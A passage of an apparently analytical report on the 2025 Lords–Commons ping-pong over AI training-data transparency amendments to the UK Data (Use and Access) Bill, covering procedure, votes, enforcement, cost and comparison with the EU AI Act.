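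Jones had a better point on 4 June when she said that 49F would take a long time to implement (Parallel Parliament). It was slower than the versions the government had already refused. Kidron knew this. She called 49F a "just in case" and said the government should go back to 49D. She also complained that ministers had found one version too comprehensive and now said another was not comprehensive enough. Both complaints are fair, but she was still defending a text she thought second best.

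49F would have been a major retreat for the novelist, because it gave her no right to anything from the developer. By 18 June 2026 she could have read a minister's opinion on how much infringement was taking place, and a draft bill that might eventually have helped her. That bill would still have had to go through committee scrutiny and then, if the government went ahead, every stage of becoming an Act. Under 49B, ministers would have had to produce draft regulations by 19 June 2026, and a vote in each House would have been enough to approve them.

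MPs rejected 49F on 3 June, and the next day the Lords voted to insist on it without changing the wording. Their formal reason was that they wished the Commons "to consider the matter again". Kidron said it was the last time she would press the case, and Stevenson, who supported her, hoped the Commons would reply with something closer to 49D. Instead, on 10 June MPs insisted on their own position and offered changes to the government's reporting duty.

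Bryant had also asked what use transparency would be if a company refused to comply and nobody could force it to. Freyberg, who reported the question to the Lords on 4 June, answered that responsible companies would comply anyway and that this would put pressure on the rest. That may be true of some companies, but a novelist would still have difficulty with one that did not want to answer. Kidron had proposed compulsory enforcement in January and again in Amendment 49B, and the Commons had removed it both times.

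### Who voted for each version

In January, when the Conservative front bench told its members not to support Kidron, she won by 19 votes. On 12 May she won by 147, mainly because 156 Conservatives voted for 49B, among them Camrose and Lord True, the party's leader in the Lords. Without the Conservatives she would have lost by 116 votes to 125.

She did even better with 49D, which UK Parliament records as passing by 171 votes. Fewer Conservatives took part, and neither Camrose nor True appears in the list, but the number of crossbenchers supporting her rose from 39 to 67. Eighteen Labour peers voted against their own government, up from seven. This time she would have won without any Conservative votes. 49D was the version she preferred, and it had the widest support outside the Conservative party.

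Support fell after that. UK Parliament lists 95 Conservatives and seven Labour peers in favour of 49F on 2 June, and 83 Conservatives and five Labour peers when the House insisted on it two days later. The Liberal Democrat vote hardly changed, staying between 53 and 60 in all four divisions. The government's vote fell from 125 to 116 over the same period, which Lord Dobbs, a Conservative, compared to Napoleon's retreat from Moscow.

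The lists do not show why people stayed away. Some may have thought 49F too weak to fight for, and others that the Lords had gone far enough. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer and former MP, gave both reasons on 4 June and did not vote. He had voted for all three texts, but now called 49F "a modest, moderate amendment that will not do the job" and said he found it hard to insist on it when the elected House had rejected it. Lord Knight, another former Labour MP, had voted for 49D but now sided with the government, partly because he feared losing the Bill and partly because ministers had made some modest concessions.

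Kidron's compromises did not win her more votes in the Lords after 19 May, and they had no visible effect on Labour MPs. Two Labour MPs voted to keep Amendment 49D on 22 May, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025), and only one voted to keep Amendment 49F on 3 June, according to its *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025). The government's majority fell to 71 on 22 May, but about half the Commons did not vote that day, a Thursday, and the majority was back up to 132 at the next division.

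Few Conservative MPs can have backed the attempt on 7 May to restore the January clauses, but 94 voted to keep 49F on 3 June, and none voted against it. This could not change the result, because Labour had a large majority, but it meant that both main opposition parties were now asking for legislation on transparency.

### 11 June: a duty in copyright law

Berkeley took over when the Bill came back to the Lords for the last time. The government's Chief Whip told members that the House had already spent nine and a half hours on four rounds of ping-pong, and asked them to be brief. Kidron spoke in support of Berkeley but had said she would not vote.

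The three earlier versions had required ministers to make regulations or publish a draft bill. His text, 49U, would instead have placed a duty directly on developers by adding a new section 21A to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Anyone who used copyright works to train an AI model for a service with UK links would have had to publish a statement identifying the works and how they had obtained them. The duty would not have applied to works for which the rights holder had granted a licence.

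The new licence exemption gave developers a reason to buy licences that the earlier versions had not. Berkeley argued that training data, more than model design, had become AI companies' main advantage over one another, so developers would not want competitors to see their lists (Westminster Brief). They could keep a work off the list by licensing it, so companies that already bought licences would have less to disclose. Those that did not would have to show both their rivals and the copyright owners what they had taken.

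Berkeley also designed 49U to avoid the argument about public money. Copyright owners enforce their rights under the 1988 Act by going to court themselves, so 49U did not need a regulator. He said Bryant had helped him the day before by telling MPs that it was not the government's job to pursue breaches of copyright. Freyberg added that the principle was already familiar, because existing rules require users of copyright works to report which works they have used to collecting societies, which gather royalties for artists.

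Amendment 49U was in one way the toughest of the four, though several peers called it modest or a compromise. It would have put a disclosure duty on developers without waiting for a report or regulations, and with no allowance for small companies. It would also have amended the 1988 Act, which Kidron's ping-pong texts had left alone. That revived an objection she had worked to avoid, because ministers said the bill was not about copyright. Bryant had told MPs on 3 June that "not a single word of copyright law" would change under the government's Bill, according to Westminster Brief.

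Berkeley relied on private lawsuits for enforcement, but 49U did not specify that failing to publish a list infringed copyright, or what a court could award if a developer refused. It set no starting date, and most of the Act was to come into force only when ministers chose. It also did not specify whether developers had to list works they had used before the new section took effect. This last omission might have been the most valuable loophole for a company whose model was already on sale. Ministers could have settled such points in regulations under 49B or 49D, but 49U would have left them to the courts.

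If it had worked as Berkeley intended, the novelist could have looked for her book in a public list without asking the developer or proving that she owned the copyright. If she found it, she would also have learned how the developer had obtained it. If it was missing, she could not have been sure why. The developer might not have used the book, or her publisher might have held the right to license it and done so without telling her. Brennan had warned a week earlier about similar deals in music. He expected the big record labels to agree licences with AI companies without including musicians in the talks.

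If the developer had published nothing, she would have had to go to court at her own expense, probably against a much richer opponent, and first argue that section 21A gave her a claim. Under the January clauses, she could have left the matter to a regulator with the power to fine the developer.

Jones replied that the government could not prejudge its consultation or its working groups, the same answer she had given to 49F. Berkeley withdrew the amendment without a vote, and the Lords accepted the Commons' substitutes.

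During that last debate a peer asked Jones why ministers would not at least take an optional power to act later. Jones answered that the government already had sufficient powers to make regulations once its work was finished, but she did not say which powers she meant. Stevenson had described a similar power on 4 June, one to regulate with no timetable. Such a power would have met the objection about prejudging the consultation more fully than any of the four texts, which all required something to happen, but it would not have guaranteed the novelist anything.

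## Why could the Commons keep removing the amendments, and why did the Lords stop?

Labour's majority let ministers win every Commons vote on the peers' amendments, but the Lords could in principle have refused to pass the Bill without those amendments. In the first two rounds of ping-pong between the Houses, a rule about public money prevented peers from insisting on their own wording. They became free to insist in June, did so once, and then let the Bill pass.

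### Financial privilege

Financial privilege, the Commons' claim to the final say on public money, lets it reject a costly Lords amendment without giving any other reason. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the Deputy Speaker told MPs on 14 May that Amendment 49B engaged financial privilege and that she would record a waiver in the Commons Journal if they agreed to the amendment. MPs were therefore free to accept it. They regularly accept Lords amendments with financial implications, according to *Companion chapter 8*, part of the Lords' guide to its procedure.

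The ruling mattered because MPs rejected 49B without proposing an alternative. Under the rules in the Companion, they then had to give privilege as their only reason, even though they had debated the merits. The Lords does not insist on an amendment rejected for this reason, but it can offer a different one. Kidron therefore had to write a new text after MPs rejected 49B, and again after they rejected 49D on the same ground. Any text that still cost public money was likely to fail in the same way, though the rule did not require her to ask for less each time.

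49B would have cost the public money because it required ministers to provide for investigations and fines, and a public body would have needed staff to carry them out. Developers would have paid for the disclosure themselves. Baroness Jones told peers on 2 June that enforcement was the issue that had "invoked financial privilege", according to UK Parliament.

The ruling on 49D is harder to explain, because it only allowed ministers to provide for enforcement. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records an opposition MP complaining on 22 May that the amendment did not require the government to spend anything. He said it would set a worrying precedent if ministers could avoid a policy debate this way.

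The threshold for financial privilege is low, however. Lord Lisvane, who had made such judgments as a senior Commons official, told the Lords that privilege worked on "something of a hair trigger". His example, in Hansard's *Lord Lisvane* (2016), was a land tax bill. Peers had added a consultation period before the Act could start, and he decided that this engaged privilege because it might delay payments. By that standard, a power to set up an enforcement scheme could have engaged privilege too, although the Deputy Speaker did not explain her ruling.

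The government side answered the MP, "The Chair says that—not us", and the Deputy Speaker confirmed it. The Chair had made the ruling, but ministers had chosen not to offer a substitute for amendment 49B or 49D. According to the Companion, when the Commons rejects a costly amendment and offers a substitute, it does not invoke privilege at that stage, and the two Houses can go on arguing about the content. Lord Parkinson, a Conservative, had a fair point when he said on 4 June that the government had wasted its first two opportunities by "hiding behind points of process".

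He was less fair about the debates, where ministers did discuss the substance. In Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025), Bryant expressed some sympathy for 49B, because an individual artist cannot afford to go to court as Getty Images can. He objected that 49B left the Secretary of State to design the enforcement, which he thought needed its own bill.

On 22 May Kyle spoke for 33 minutes of a one-hour debate and criticised 49D because it did "not include powers of enforcement". But the amendment allowed for such powers, and they were the likeliest source of its cost. The government's formal reason for asking MPs to reject 49D was that it would cost money, yet Kyle was complaining that it lacked the part that would probably have cost the most.

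Amendment 49F asked only for a ministerial statement and a draft bill, so it did not need anyone to enforce it. One of its supporters told the Lords on 2 June that nothing in it engaged financial privilege. When MPs rejected it the next day, they gave reasons about its content. Peers had wanted such reasons from the start, and getting them meant they could now insist on the amendment.

### Insistence and the risk of deadlock

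A House insists when it sends the other House the same amendment, or the same refusal, without a substitute. Under the Companion, a bill falls through "double insistence" when one House insists on an amendment, the other insists on rejecting it, and neither has offered an alternative. UK Parliament's order paper for the last debate sets out the moves on this Bill, which show how close the Houses came to double insistence.

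| Date | Move | What the other House could do next |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | The Commons rejects 49B because of its cost | Offer a substitute or give way |
| 19 May | The Lords drops 49B and offers 49D | Accept, change, replace or reject it |
| 22 May | The Commons rejects 49D because of its cost | Offer a substitute or give way |
| 2 June | The Lords drops 49D and offers 49F | Accept, change, replace or reject it |
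| 3 June | The Commons rejects 49F because of its content | Insist, offer a substitute or give way |
| 4 June | The Lords insists on 49F | Accept it, offer a substitute, or insist without one and lose the Bill |
| 10 June | The Commons insists on its rejection and offers substitutes | Accept them, offer another substitute or insist again |
| 11 June | The Lords accepts the substitutes | Nothing; the Bill is ready for Royal Assent |

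On 4 June Baroness Jones told peers they were deciding whether the whole Bill should fall if the government did not accept Kidron's amendment, 49F. She called this an unprecedented attempt to "collapse" a bill. Kidron replied that the Commons could still accept 49F, offer something in its place, or insist with no substitute and lose the Bill. She had checked with the Public Bill Office, whose officials advise peers on legislation, that her motion could not kill the Bill.

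Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, asked Jones to confirm this. She answered that the primacy of the Commons was paramount. When Baroness O'Loan, a crossbencher, asked again, Jones said only that there was a danger of collapse if the Lords continued as it was.

Kidron's account was correct. The Lords had not insisted on any of its amendments before that day, and a double insistence requires both Houses to insist. Jones was describing what might happen at the next step, and only if the government chose to offer nothing.

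Even a double insistence might not have caused the Bill to fail. Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, states that "there is no binding rule of order" for these exchanges and that the Houses can vary their practice if they want to save a bill. The clerks of both Houses quoted this passage in an agreed statement, which Amos (2004) presented to the Lords after the Houses had apparently reached double insistence on a planning bill by accident. The Lords passed a motion so that it could carry on considering that bill. The Hansard Society's *Ping pong and packaging* says of this stage of a bill that "we are making it up as we go along".

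Bryant avoided double insistence on 10 June by moving a single motion that insisted on rejecting 49F and offered changes to the government's reporting duty in its place. The clerks had agreed in 2004 that a House could insist on rejecting several amendments, offer a substitute for only one of them in the same motion, and still avoid double insistence. Bryant's motion was simpler because only one amendment was in dispute and all his substitutes were for it. The government did the same six months later with its employment bill. Vaz's *Employment Rights Bill* lists a motion of 8 December 2025 that insisted on rejecting a Lords amendment and proposed two others in its place.

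The changes Bryant offered were the same as those Jones had put to peers on 4 June, when they chose to insist instead. Kidron said it was a pretence to call them amendments in lieu "in any meaningful sense". Her complaint about the lack of compromise was reasonable, but the Companion does not require a substitute to go halfway towards what the other House wants. Peers could therefore force the government to choose between losing the Bill and offering something, but they could not make it offer a transparency rule.

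### The elected House and a bill that began in the Lords

Most peers accepted that the elected House should have the final say, but they disagreed about when the Lords should give way. Jones told them that MPs had already expressed their view on AI and copyright three times. Bryant said the unelected House should be cautious, especially when the governing party had barely a fifth of its members. Kidron said she also believed in the pre-eminence of the Commons, but that by convention the Lords asks ministers to think again, they bring something back, and the two sides compromise.

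Several former ministers thought the government had broken its side of that convention. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, recalled that when he was a minister in the Commons, the government would talk to whoever had proposed a Lords amendment and try to reach a compromise. Lord Rooker, a Labour peer who had spent 27 years as an MP, said that in ping-pong the Commons had been able to vote only yes or no, because the government had offered no amendment of its own. He argued that if the Lords insisted, the government would have to offer MPs a choice. Their insistence did force the government to put amendments to MPs, but not the kind Rooker had in mind.

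Lord Knight said he was giving way partly because the Bill was in Labour's manifesto. Under the Salisbury convention, the Lords does not block a bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's election manifesto. Clement-Jones replied that the Bill was not a manifesto commitment, so the convention did not apply.

Both had exaggerated. The Bill carried out some manifesto promises, including a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, but much of it came from the previous government's legislation. In any case, peers were trying to add to the Bill, not remove a promised measure. The convention would have mattered more if they had been ready to let the Bill fall. Labour's manifesto also supported Kidron's case, since it promised to "support, maintain and promote the UK's strong copyright regime".

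The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 gave the peers a better argument. The Acts let certain bills become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes them in two successive sessions of Parliament, at least a year apart. This has happened only seven times since 1911, according to the Hansard Society, but ministers can usually threaten it. They could not do so here because the Acts do not apply to bills that begin in the Lords, as the Data Bill did. If it had fallen, ministers would have had to start again with a new bill. Even if they had introduced that bill in the Commons, they would have had to wait more than a year to override the Lords.

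Bryant told MPs it was "simply not true" that different rules applied because the Bill had started in the Lords. Hansard shows he was talking about double insistence, and he was right about that, since it kills a bill wherever it began. But the government would have found it harder to recover from losing this Bill than one that began in the Commons. Jones said Kidron had used the point in a letter to peers, telling them that if they insisted, the government would have to accept the amendment or let the Bill fall. If so, the letter left out the option of a substitute, which Kidron mentioned in her speech and the government chose.

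Lord Russell, a crossbencher, answered the charge that such a long dispute was improper. He cited Lords Library figures showing that 14 bills that began in the Lords had gone through three or more rounds of ping-pong since 1997. Eleven went to three rounds, one to four and two to five. Clement-Jones recalled a 2001 dispute over a health bill that ended after about three rounds, when Alan Milburn, the Labour minister responsible, compromised.

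By the government's count, the debate on 11 June opened the fifth round on the Data Bill, which put it level with the longest in Russell's list. Bryant conceded that other bills had gone to five rounds, but said those disputes had been about the bills' contents, while this one was about something the Bill left out. This distinction made no difference to the rules, but it was a reasonable political argument because supporters of the Bill's other measures were waiting for peers and ministers to settle a separate subject.

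### Why the peers gave way

Before the vote on 4 June, Kidron promised twice that she would accept whatever the Commons did next. Parallel Parliament records her saying she would not stand before the House again to press her case. Peers who worried about defying the Commons could support her more easily because they knew she would not ask them to insist a second time.

Kidron had publicly promised not to pursue double insistence, so ministers also knew that they needed to win only one more vote in the Commons. PoliticsHome (2024) had reported one peer's view that a "credible threat" of double insistence could strengthen the Lords in negotiations. Bryant read Kidron's promise out to MPs on 10 June before asking them to reject her amendment again. Kidron may have had no better choice, because threatening to destroy the Bill would probably have lost her votes.

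She also wanted the Bill passed because she had campaigned for its provisions on preserving a dead child's online data for coroners. She said she resented the suggestion that she would do anything to undermine the whole Bill. Other peers did not want to lose its new offences on intimate deepfakes.

Ministers also warned about trade. The European Union allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose data protection it considers adequate, and Bryant said the UK could not renew that status without settled law, which meant passing the Bill. Clement-Jones had told peers that, if anything, the Bill's contents made adequacy harder to secure. Both could have been right, since the EU might want a finished law and still dislike parts of it.

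The Conservative front bench had supported Kidron in the first round but did not want the exchange to continue. On 4 June, Camrose called the government's conduct "reprehensible" but said his party would ultimately respect the will of the elected House. The party took the same position a week later. Forsyth said it had whipped its peers on the principle that they should not challenge the Commons repeatedly. He intended to rebel because he thought the principle depended on the Commons showing the Lords some respect.

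Kidron could still have won after losing Conservative support. Without the Conservatives' 83 votes, she would have won by 138 to 116 on 4 June. But the government held the 11 June debate during the Lords' dinner break. Forsyth said he could not remember this happening with ping-pong in about 25 years, and he regretted that more members had not been there to hear Kidron. Clement-Jones promised Liberal Democrat support "to the hilt", but Kidron was not going to vote.

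Labour support for the amendments was also weakening. Knight went back to supporting the government on 4 June, even though he said it had handled the matter "appallingly".

Lord Liddle, the only Labour backbencher to speak for the government on 2 June, argued that peers should withdraw gracefully because Kidron had already won: no government could now act on copyright without taking account of her concerns. His argument assumed that ministers would remember the defeat after the pressure had gone. Kidron doubted they would, and warned on 4 June that inaction was "a powerful tool in politics".

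On 11 June Berkeley opened by saying he would have to call a vote if the government gave no meaningful response. A vote would not have endangered the Bill, because his motion offered a new substitute, 49U, and would only have sent the Bill back to the Commons. That might have led to a sixth round, which is more rounds than any bill in Russell's list had. Jones promised nothing new and repeated her assurance that the government's plans would give copyright holders as much protection as possible.

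Berkeley withdrew anyway. According to Westminster Brief, he said that "enough probably is enough", and that many Labour peers felt torn and he did not want to put them through another vote. He wanted to show the Commons that the Lords could make its point with dignity, and said he trusted the government to listen.

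## Was a transparency duty the right answer?

Ministers accepted the need for transparency about training data. Bryant told MPs on 14 May that "we all agree that we should introduce transparency measures". Parallel Parliament's *All 6 Baroness Harding of Winscombe contributions* records Lord Brennan quoting him in the Lords five days later. The debate on the merits was about whether a duty would work without wider reform, whether Britain could impose it on foreign companies, and what it would cost.

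### Would disclosure help owners enforce their rights?

Kidron's central claim in the 12 May debate, reproduced by Westminster Brief, was that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". Lord Black, deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group, thought most disputes would never reach court, because developers who had to declare their sources would negotiate licences to avoid a lawsuit.

An episode that spring supports Kidron's claim more than Black's prediction. In March 2025, *The Atlantic* published an online search tool for LibGen, a library of pirated books that Meta had used to train its models. British authors found their books in it, and some protested outside Meta's London office in April. They now had the information they had wanted, but it gave them no claim in a British court over copying done elsewhere.

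Bryant doubted that companies would comply with a transparency rule, and told MPs on 3 June that without enforcement it would not make "the blindest bit of difference". He had some grounds for this doubt. Whittingdale said that AI companies were already ignoring robots.txt, and another MP reminded Bryant that the last government's working group on AI and copyright had lapsed because AI companies did not engage with it (Westminster Brief). Bryant replied that ministers would make sure the companies engaged this time.

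Lord Freyberg answered that responsible companies would comply anyway, and that without disclosure the less responsible ones had a competitive advantage. A developer that pays for its material bears a cost that its rivals avoid, and outsiders cannot tell which developers have paid. This is a good reason to have a duty, but a company that had taken books from a pirate site would have the most to lose by admitting it, and probably only the threat of a penalty would make it do so. Bryant's objection is therefore strong against 49D but weak against 49B, which required enforcement.

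Baroness Jones said on 12 May that even full disclosure would not be a "silver bullet" for small creators, because they would still have to seek redress through the courts. The licensing market suggests she was right. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* had both made deals with OpenAI without any new law, but they are large publishers with lawyers. A Conservative peer who lives on his royalties told the Lords on 2 June that AI companies had bought only one of his 20 books, for about £3,000, according to UK Parliament. Few authors would go to court over that sum, so they would need a collecting society to negotiate for them all, and none of the amendments provided for one.

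One crossbencher argued that people need to know what a model learned from to judge its strengths and weaknesses, a reason for transparency that does not depend on lawsuits. He cited Vallance as having said the same. But a general description of the data would be enough to make that judgment, so his argument does not support a right to trace individual works.

### Was it too early, and would a power for later have been enough?

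The government complained that peers were legislating piecemeal as well as prejudging its consultation. Bryant wanted a law that dealt with AI and copyright "in the round", including who, if anyone, should own what an AI system produces. He also said that a prominent figure in music had explained to him in detail what transparency would require in that industry, and had added that publishing would need something completely different.

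Supporters of the amendments answered that owners would need information whatever rule Parliament chose, as Stowell had argued in January. They were right, but how much information owners need depends on the rule. If developers need a licence for every work, owners have to be able to find every work of theirs that was used. If developers may use anything whose owner has not opted out, owners mainly need to check that a developer respected their choice, and a dated list of the sites it crawled might be enough. Ministers had a reason to settle the main rule before writing detailed disclosure rules, but 49D would have let them work in that order.

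Bryant objected on constitutional grounds to 49F, the version that asked for a draft bill. He said he could not think of any earlier bill that had required a future one and specified its contents. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 had done this. Section 16 gave ministers six months to publish a draft bill on environmental principles, listed the principles, and required the draft to create a public authority that could take enforcement action. Ministers published the draft in December 2018, but Parliament did not pass the resulting Environment Act until November 2021. That delay supports Bryant's other complaint, that a draft bill is a slow way to change the law.

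Several Labour members suggested a way round the problem of timing. On 19 May, Brennan asked for a permissive power, "a 'may' instead of a 'must'", which would put pressure on developers without obliging ministers to act. Polly Billington, a Labour MP, cited the Digital Economy Bill, which became law in 2010, as a precedent. Lord Mandelson, then the business secretary, had included a provision known as the Napster clause, after the file-sharing service, so that the government could step in if illegal downloading began to seriously damage the music industry.

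Her example shows that a government can take a power in reserve, but the results are less encouraging. Lord Vaizey, a Conservative who became the minister responsible later in 2010, told the Lords that the 2010 legislation had been unworkable because it pursued teenagers in their bedrooms. He said the music industry recovered because courts blocked pirate sites and services such as Spotify offered people a reasonable price.

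According to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), Kyle gave MPs three reasons for refusing a reserve power. He would want to consult thoroughly before using it, his successors might use it in very different ways, and Parliament ought to approve a full set of rules itself. Bryant repeated his February complaint about leaving the law to regulations. These are reasonable objections to a broad power, but they do not fit what Jones told peers on 11 June. She rejected the same idea on the grounds that the government's existing powers were sufficient, which would mean ministers already had the discretion that Kyle considered destabilising.

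She was probably wrong, because it is hard to find a statute that would let ministers require disclosure. Ministers made the 2016 reporting rules for collecting societies, which Freyberg cited that evening, under the European Communities Act 1972. That Act let them put EU law into effect by regulation, but Parliament repealed it when the UK left the EU. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives ministers powers over particular subjects, such as licensing bodies, but no general power to make developers disclose their sources.

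The smart data part of the Data Bill came closest to giving ministers the power to impose a transparency duty without a separate law. It lets them require traders to publish information about the goods, services and digital content they supply, and a minister could argue that this covers a model's training data. But the government had presented those powers as a way to help customers compare and switch suppliers, so a developer would have had good grounds to challenge regulations that used them to help copyright owners. Kidron borrowed wording from that part for 49B and still thought she needed a separate clause. Ministers also talked as if they needed a new law, as when Kyle promised MPs legislation as soon as he could propose it.

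### Could the rule bind models trained abroad?

Kyle told MPs on 22 May that others had already scraped much of the internet's creative content abroad, and that Britain should not pretend to have "extraterritorial reach that we simply do not have".

He was right about infringement, but the amendments in ping-pong dealt with disclosure. The duty would have applied to companies with "links with the United Kingdom", a test taken from the Online Safety Act. That test depended on a company's British users or market, wherever it had trained the model. A foreign food company must likewise label what it sells in British shops, wherever its factory is. Vaizey thought Ofcom, the communications regulator, was enforcing the Act well enough to take on AI and copyright too.

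The rule would have worked best against companies with staff and revenue in Britain, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, because a regulator could collect a fine from them. It would have done little about a Chinese developer that puts a model online for anyone to download. A British firm that built a service on that model would have had to make the disclosure instead, and the cost of doing so is a problem.

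A company could also have left the British market. Jones warned that developers, including British ones, might hesitate to offer their services in the UK. Brennan replied that Britain had always led on copyright by setting a high standard and getting other countries to match it. Whittingdale said that technology companies had made similar threats about investment before every previous law but never carried them out. That may be true of investment, but companies do sometimes hold back products. Meta and Apple both delayed AI features in the European Union in 2024 and blamed its rules.

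Kyle had a stronger case about what owners could do with the information. Getty Images knew that Stability AI had trained its image generator on some of Getty's photographs, but it dropped its training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. None of the ping-pong amendments required developers to say where they had trained their models, and only the January clause on overseas copying would have closed the gap.

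His own solution was a bill that would encourage companies to come to Britain and obey its law. That would work only if developers liked the British rules, and Google and OpenAI had clearly stated which rules they wanted.

### What would itemised disclosure have cost?

OpenAI asked the government for a broad copyright exemption. Google said that training on the open web "must be free" and that "excessive transparency requirements" could hinder AI development and make the UK less competitive. Lord Russell read both positions to the Lords on 4 June, according to Parallel Parliament.

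The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took a similar view of 49B. Ayesha Bhatti, its head of digital policy for the UK and EU, said the amendment would make developers disclose "all individual works" and would limit access to data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*. The first claim is close to the text, which required a mechanism for finding each work. The second claim is misleading because 49B would not have prohibited any copying. It would have limited access only by making unlicensed copying easier to detect, which was its purpose.

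Lord Tarassenko, who founded two AI companies and has written three books, made the most detailed case against the amendment. He accepted that using pirated books should be treated as illegal, but he was concerned about material from the open web. He said the UK has no register of copyright works, so a developer would have to check each item. At one second per item, checking a typical training set of a billion items would take 31 years and eight months, and checking one of ten million would take a third of a year.

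His arithmetic is correct, but he assumed that one person or machine would do the checking. A thousand machines would finish the larger job in under 12 days. He also assumed that developers would have to work out who owned each item, but 49B only required them to say what they had used and let owners search it. The calculation is a better objection to 49U, the last version, which required a list of *copyright* works and exempted licensed ones. A developer would have had to sort its data by legal status or list everything to be safe.

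Jones had a more practical worry, that a search for one person's work might miss it because much online material has no clear metadata (information attached to a file, such as its author and date). Freyberg pointed to LAION, a public dataset documenting more than five billion images, which companies already search on behalf of particular copyright owners. So scale alone does not make such searches impractical, at least for images. But a developer might not be able to do the same with text it has cut up, stripped of its source and mixed with other text, or with data it used years ago and kept no record of. Ministers could have dealt with the missing records by applying regulations only to future models.

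Kidron said that AI companies and experts had discussed these problems with creators at a five-hour meeting she hosted in May. By her account, they had many technical solutions and agreed that the technology would follow once the incentives changed. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, had argued in January that developers could clearly control what their models contained, because the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would not discuss Tiananmen Square. The comparison is poor because a developer can train a chatbot to refuse a question without keeping any record of its training data.

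Trade secrecy is a more serious objection. A developer's choice of sources is commercially valuable, and Berkeley relied on that when he designed 49U to make companies buy licences rather than publish a list. But secrecy is a reason to limit who sees the information, and 49D would have let ministers do that by having developers answer individual copyright owners privately. Some information would still have leaked, because large publishers could have pooled their answers, but they would not have learned how the developer filtered the data or how much weight it gave each source.

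Tarassenko was also worried about small firms. Developers can now make small models that imitate much larger ones, a process called distillation, and thousands of people adapt such models on ordinary laptops. He cited a survey by the polling company JL Partners of 500 British AI developers and investors, in which 94 per cent relied on models built with public web data and 66 per cent said that projects would move abroad if British data laws were stricter than those elsewhere. The second figure is weak evidence, because it concerns data laws in general and people who oppose a law have an incentive to say they would leave.

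49B would still have been a real problem for small firms. It would have required information from every stage of a model's development, and a start-up that adapts a DeepSeek model cannot know what DeepSeek trained it on. Ministers would have had to use their power to set lighter rules for small companies. Freyberg thought transparency would help British start-ups compete with the American giants, but it would probably help only those that pay for their data.

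Nobody estimated the total cost. Jones gave the lack of an impact assessment as a reason to wait, though her department was in the best position to produce one.

### How does the European Union do it?

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires a company that offers a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it trained on. The European Commission issued the template for this summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

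In the template, the developer names the large public datasets it used, its crawlers and the period in which they collected data. For scraped material, the developer lists the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount it took from them. Small companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer does not list individual works. Under the Act, it must be comprehensive without going into technical detail, to protect trade secrets.

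A novelist could learn from such a summary that a developer had used a named collection of pirated books, and then search that collection for her own. If her book came from a minor website or a private collection, she would probably learn nothing. A large newspaper would do better, since its site is more likely to be in the top 10 per cent.

The EU rule applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, wherever they trained their models, which weakens Kyle's argument about reach. It also supports the objection to itemised lists, since European legislators wanted transparency and still decided against them. Britain could have required the same summary with little extra work for companies already writing one for Brussels. But that would not have met the requirements of 49D, which entitled owners to information that would let them identify the use of their own works.

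### What do the economic figures measure?

Supporters of the amendments repeatedly cited a creative sector worth £126 billion a year and employing 2.4 million people. Both figures come from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which publishes annual estimates of the sector's gross value added, roughly its contribution to national output. Jones and Camrose instead said £124 billion, which Camrose gave as the figure for 2023. The £126 billion appears to be the department's earlier figure for 2022. On 12 May, a former intellectual property minister said £160 billion without explaining the figure.

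The department's definition of the creative industries includes software and computer services, which account for around two-fifths of the total, so the £126 billion covers some of the companies that build AI. Kidron also said that the sector was largely made up of freelancers, whose royalties have to cover their pensions and sick pay. Royalties do matter a great deal to many writers and composers, but fewer than a third of the sector's workers are self-employed. The headline figures show that the sector is large, but not how much of its income depends on works that AI companies copy, or how much a transparency duty would have protected.

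For the government, Jones told peers on 4 June that the rest of the Bill would grow the economy by £10 billion and save the NHS 140,000 hours of staff time a year. She also said it could reduce medication errors by 6.8 million and prevent 20 deaths a year. She gave no source, but the first two figures had appeared in the government's October 2024 press release launching the Bill. She did not mention that the £10 billion was spread over ten years. That sum was at risk only if the Bill fell, and the copyright dispute delayed the Bill by about a month.

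Vaizey was the only speaker to play down both sides' fears. He said on 2 June that the creative industries would not collapse without the amendment and that British AI would not come to a halt if it passed. He had no figures for this either, but nobody in the Commons or the Lords produced any to contradict him.

### The campaign outside Parliament

Creators were campaigning before the votes in May. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a silent album called *Is This What We Want?*. It consisted of recordings of empty studios, and its track titles together formed the message that the government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies. National and regional newspapers carried the same "Make It Fair" cover that day. Just before the Lords voted on 12 May, about 400 artists and business leaders,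 including Paul McCartney and Elton John, wrote to the Prime Minister in support of Kidron's amendment.

Interest extended beyond famous people. Victoria Collins told MPs that the British Deaf Association had contacted her about AI companies that wanted large amounts of sign language video and might use it without the signers' consent.

The album and the newspaper covers were protests against the opt-out exception, which was in the consultation, not the Bill. Bryant complained that people wrongly believed the Bill weakened copyright, and some peers did speak as if it did. Lord Baker, a Conservative, called it "a wrong and disgraceful Bill". The confusion helped Kidron, because anger about the opt-out became support for transparency. But it also let ministers answer a charge she had not made, by repeating that the Bill did not change copyright law.

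### Did American pressure shape the government's position?

The government's refusal to offer even a reserve power led some peers to look for a hidden reason. Britain and the United States had announced a trade deal on 8 May, four days before the first vote in ping-pong. On 2 June Lord Dobbs, a Conservative peer and novelist, asked for an absolute guarantee that ministers had given no private undertakings on AI and copyright during the talks. He got no answer that day. On 4 June Lord Pannick, a crossbencher and barrister, asked how much weight the government had given to American concerns when it resisted Kidron's amendments.

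Jones replied that there were "no side deals in any agreement in the trade deal with the US". This answered Dobbs but not Pannick, because a government can consider an ally's wishes without promising anything. She added only that Britain needed a solution that suited it, and that other countries would have their own agendas.

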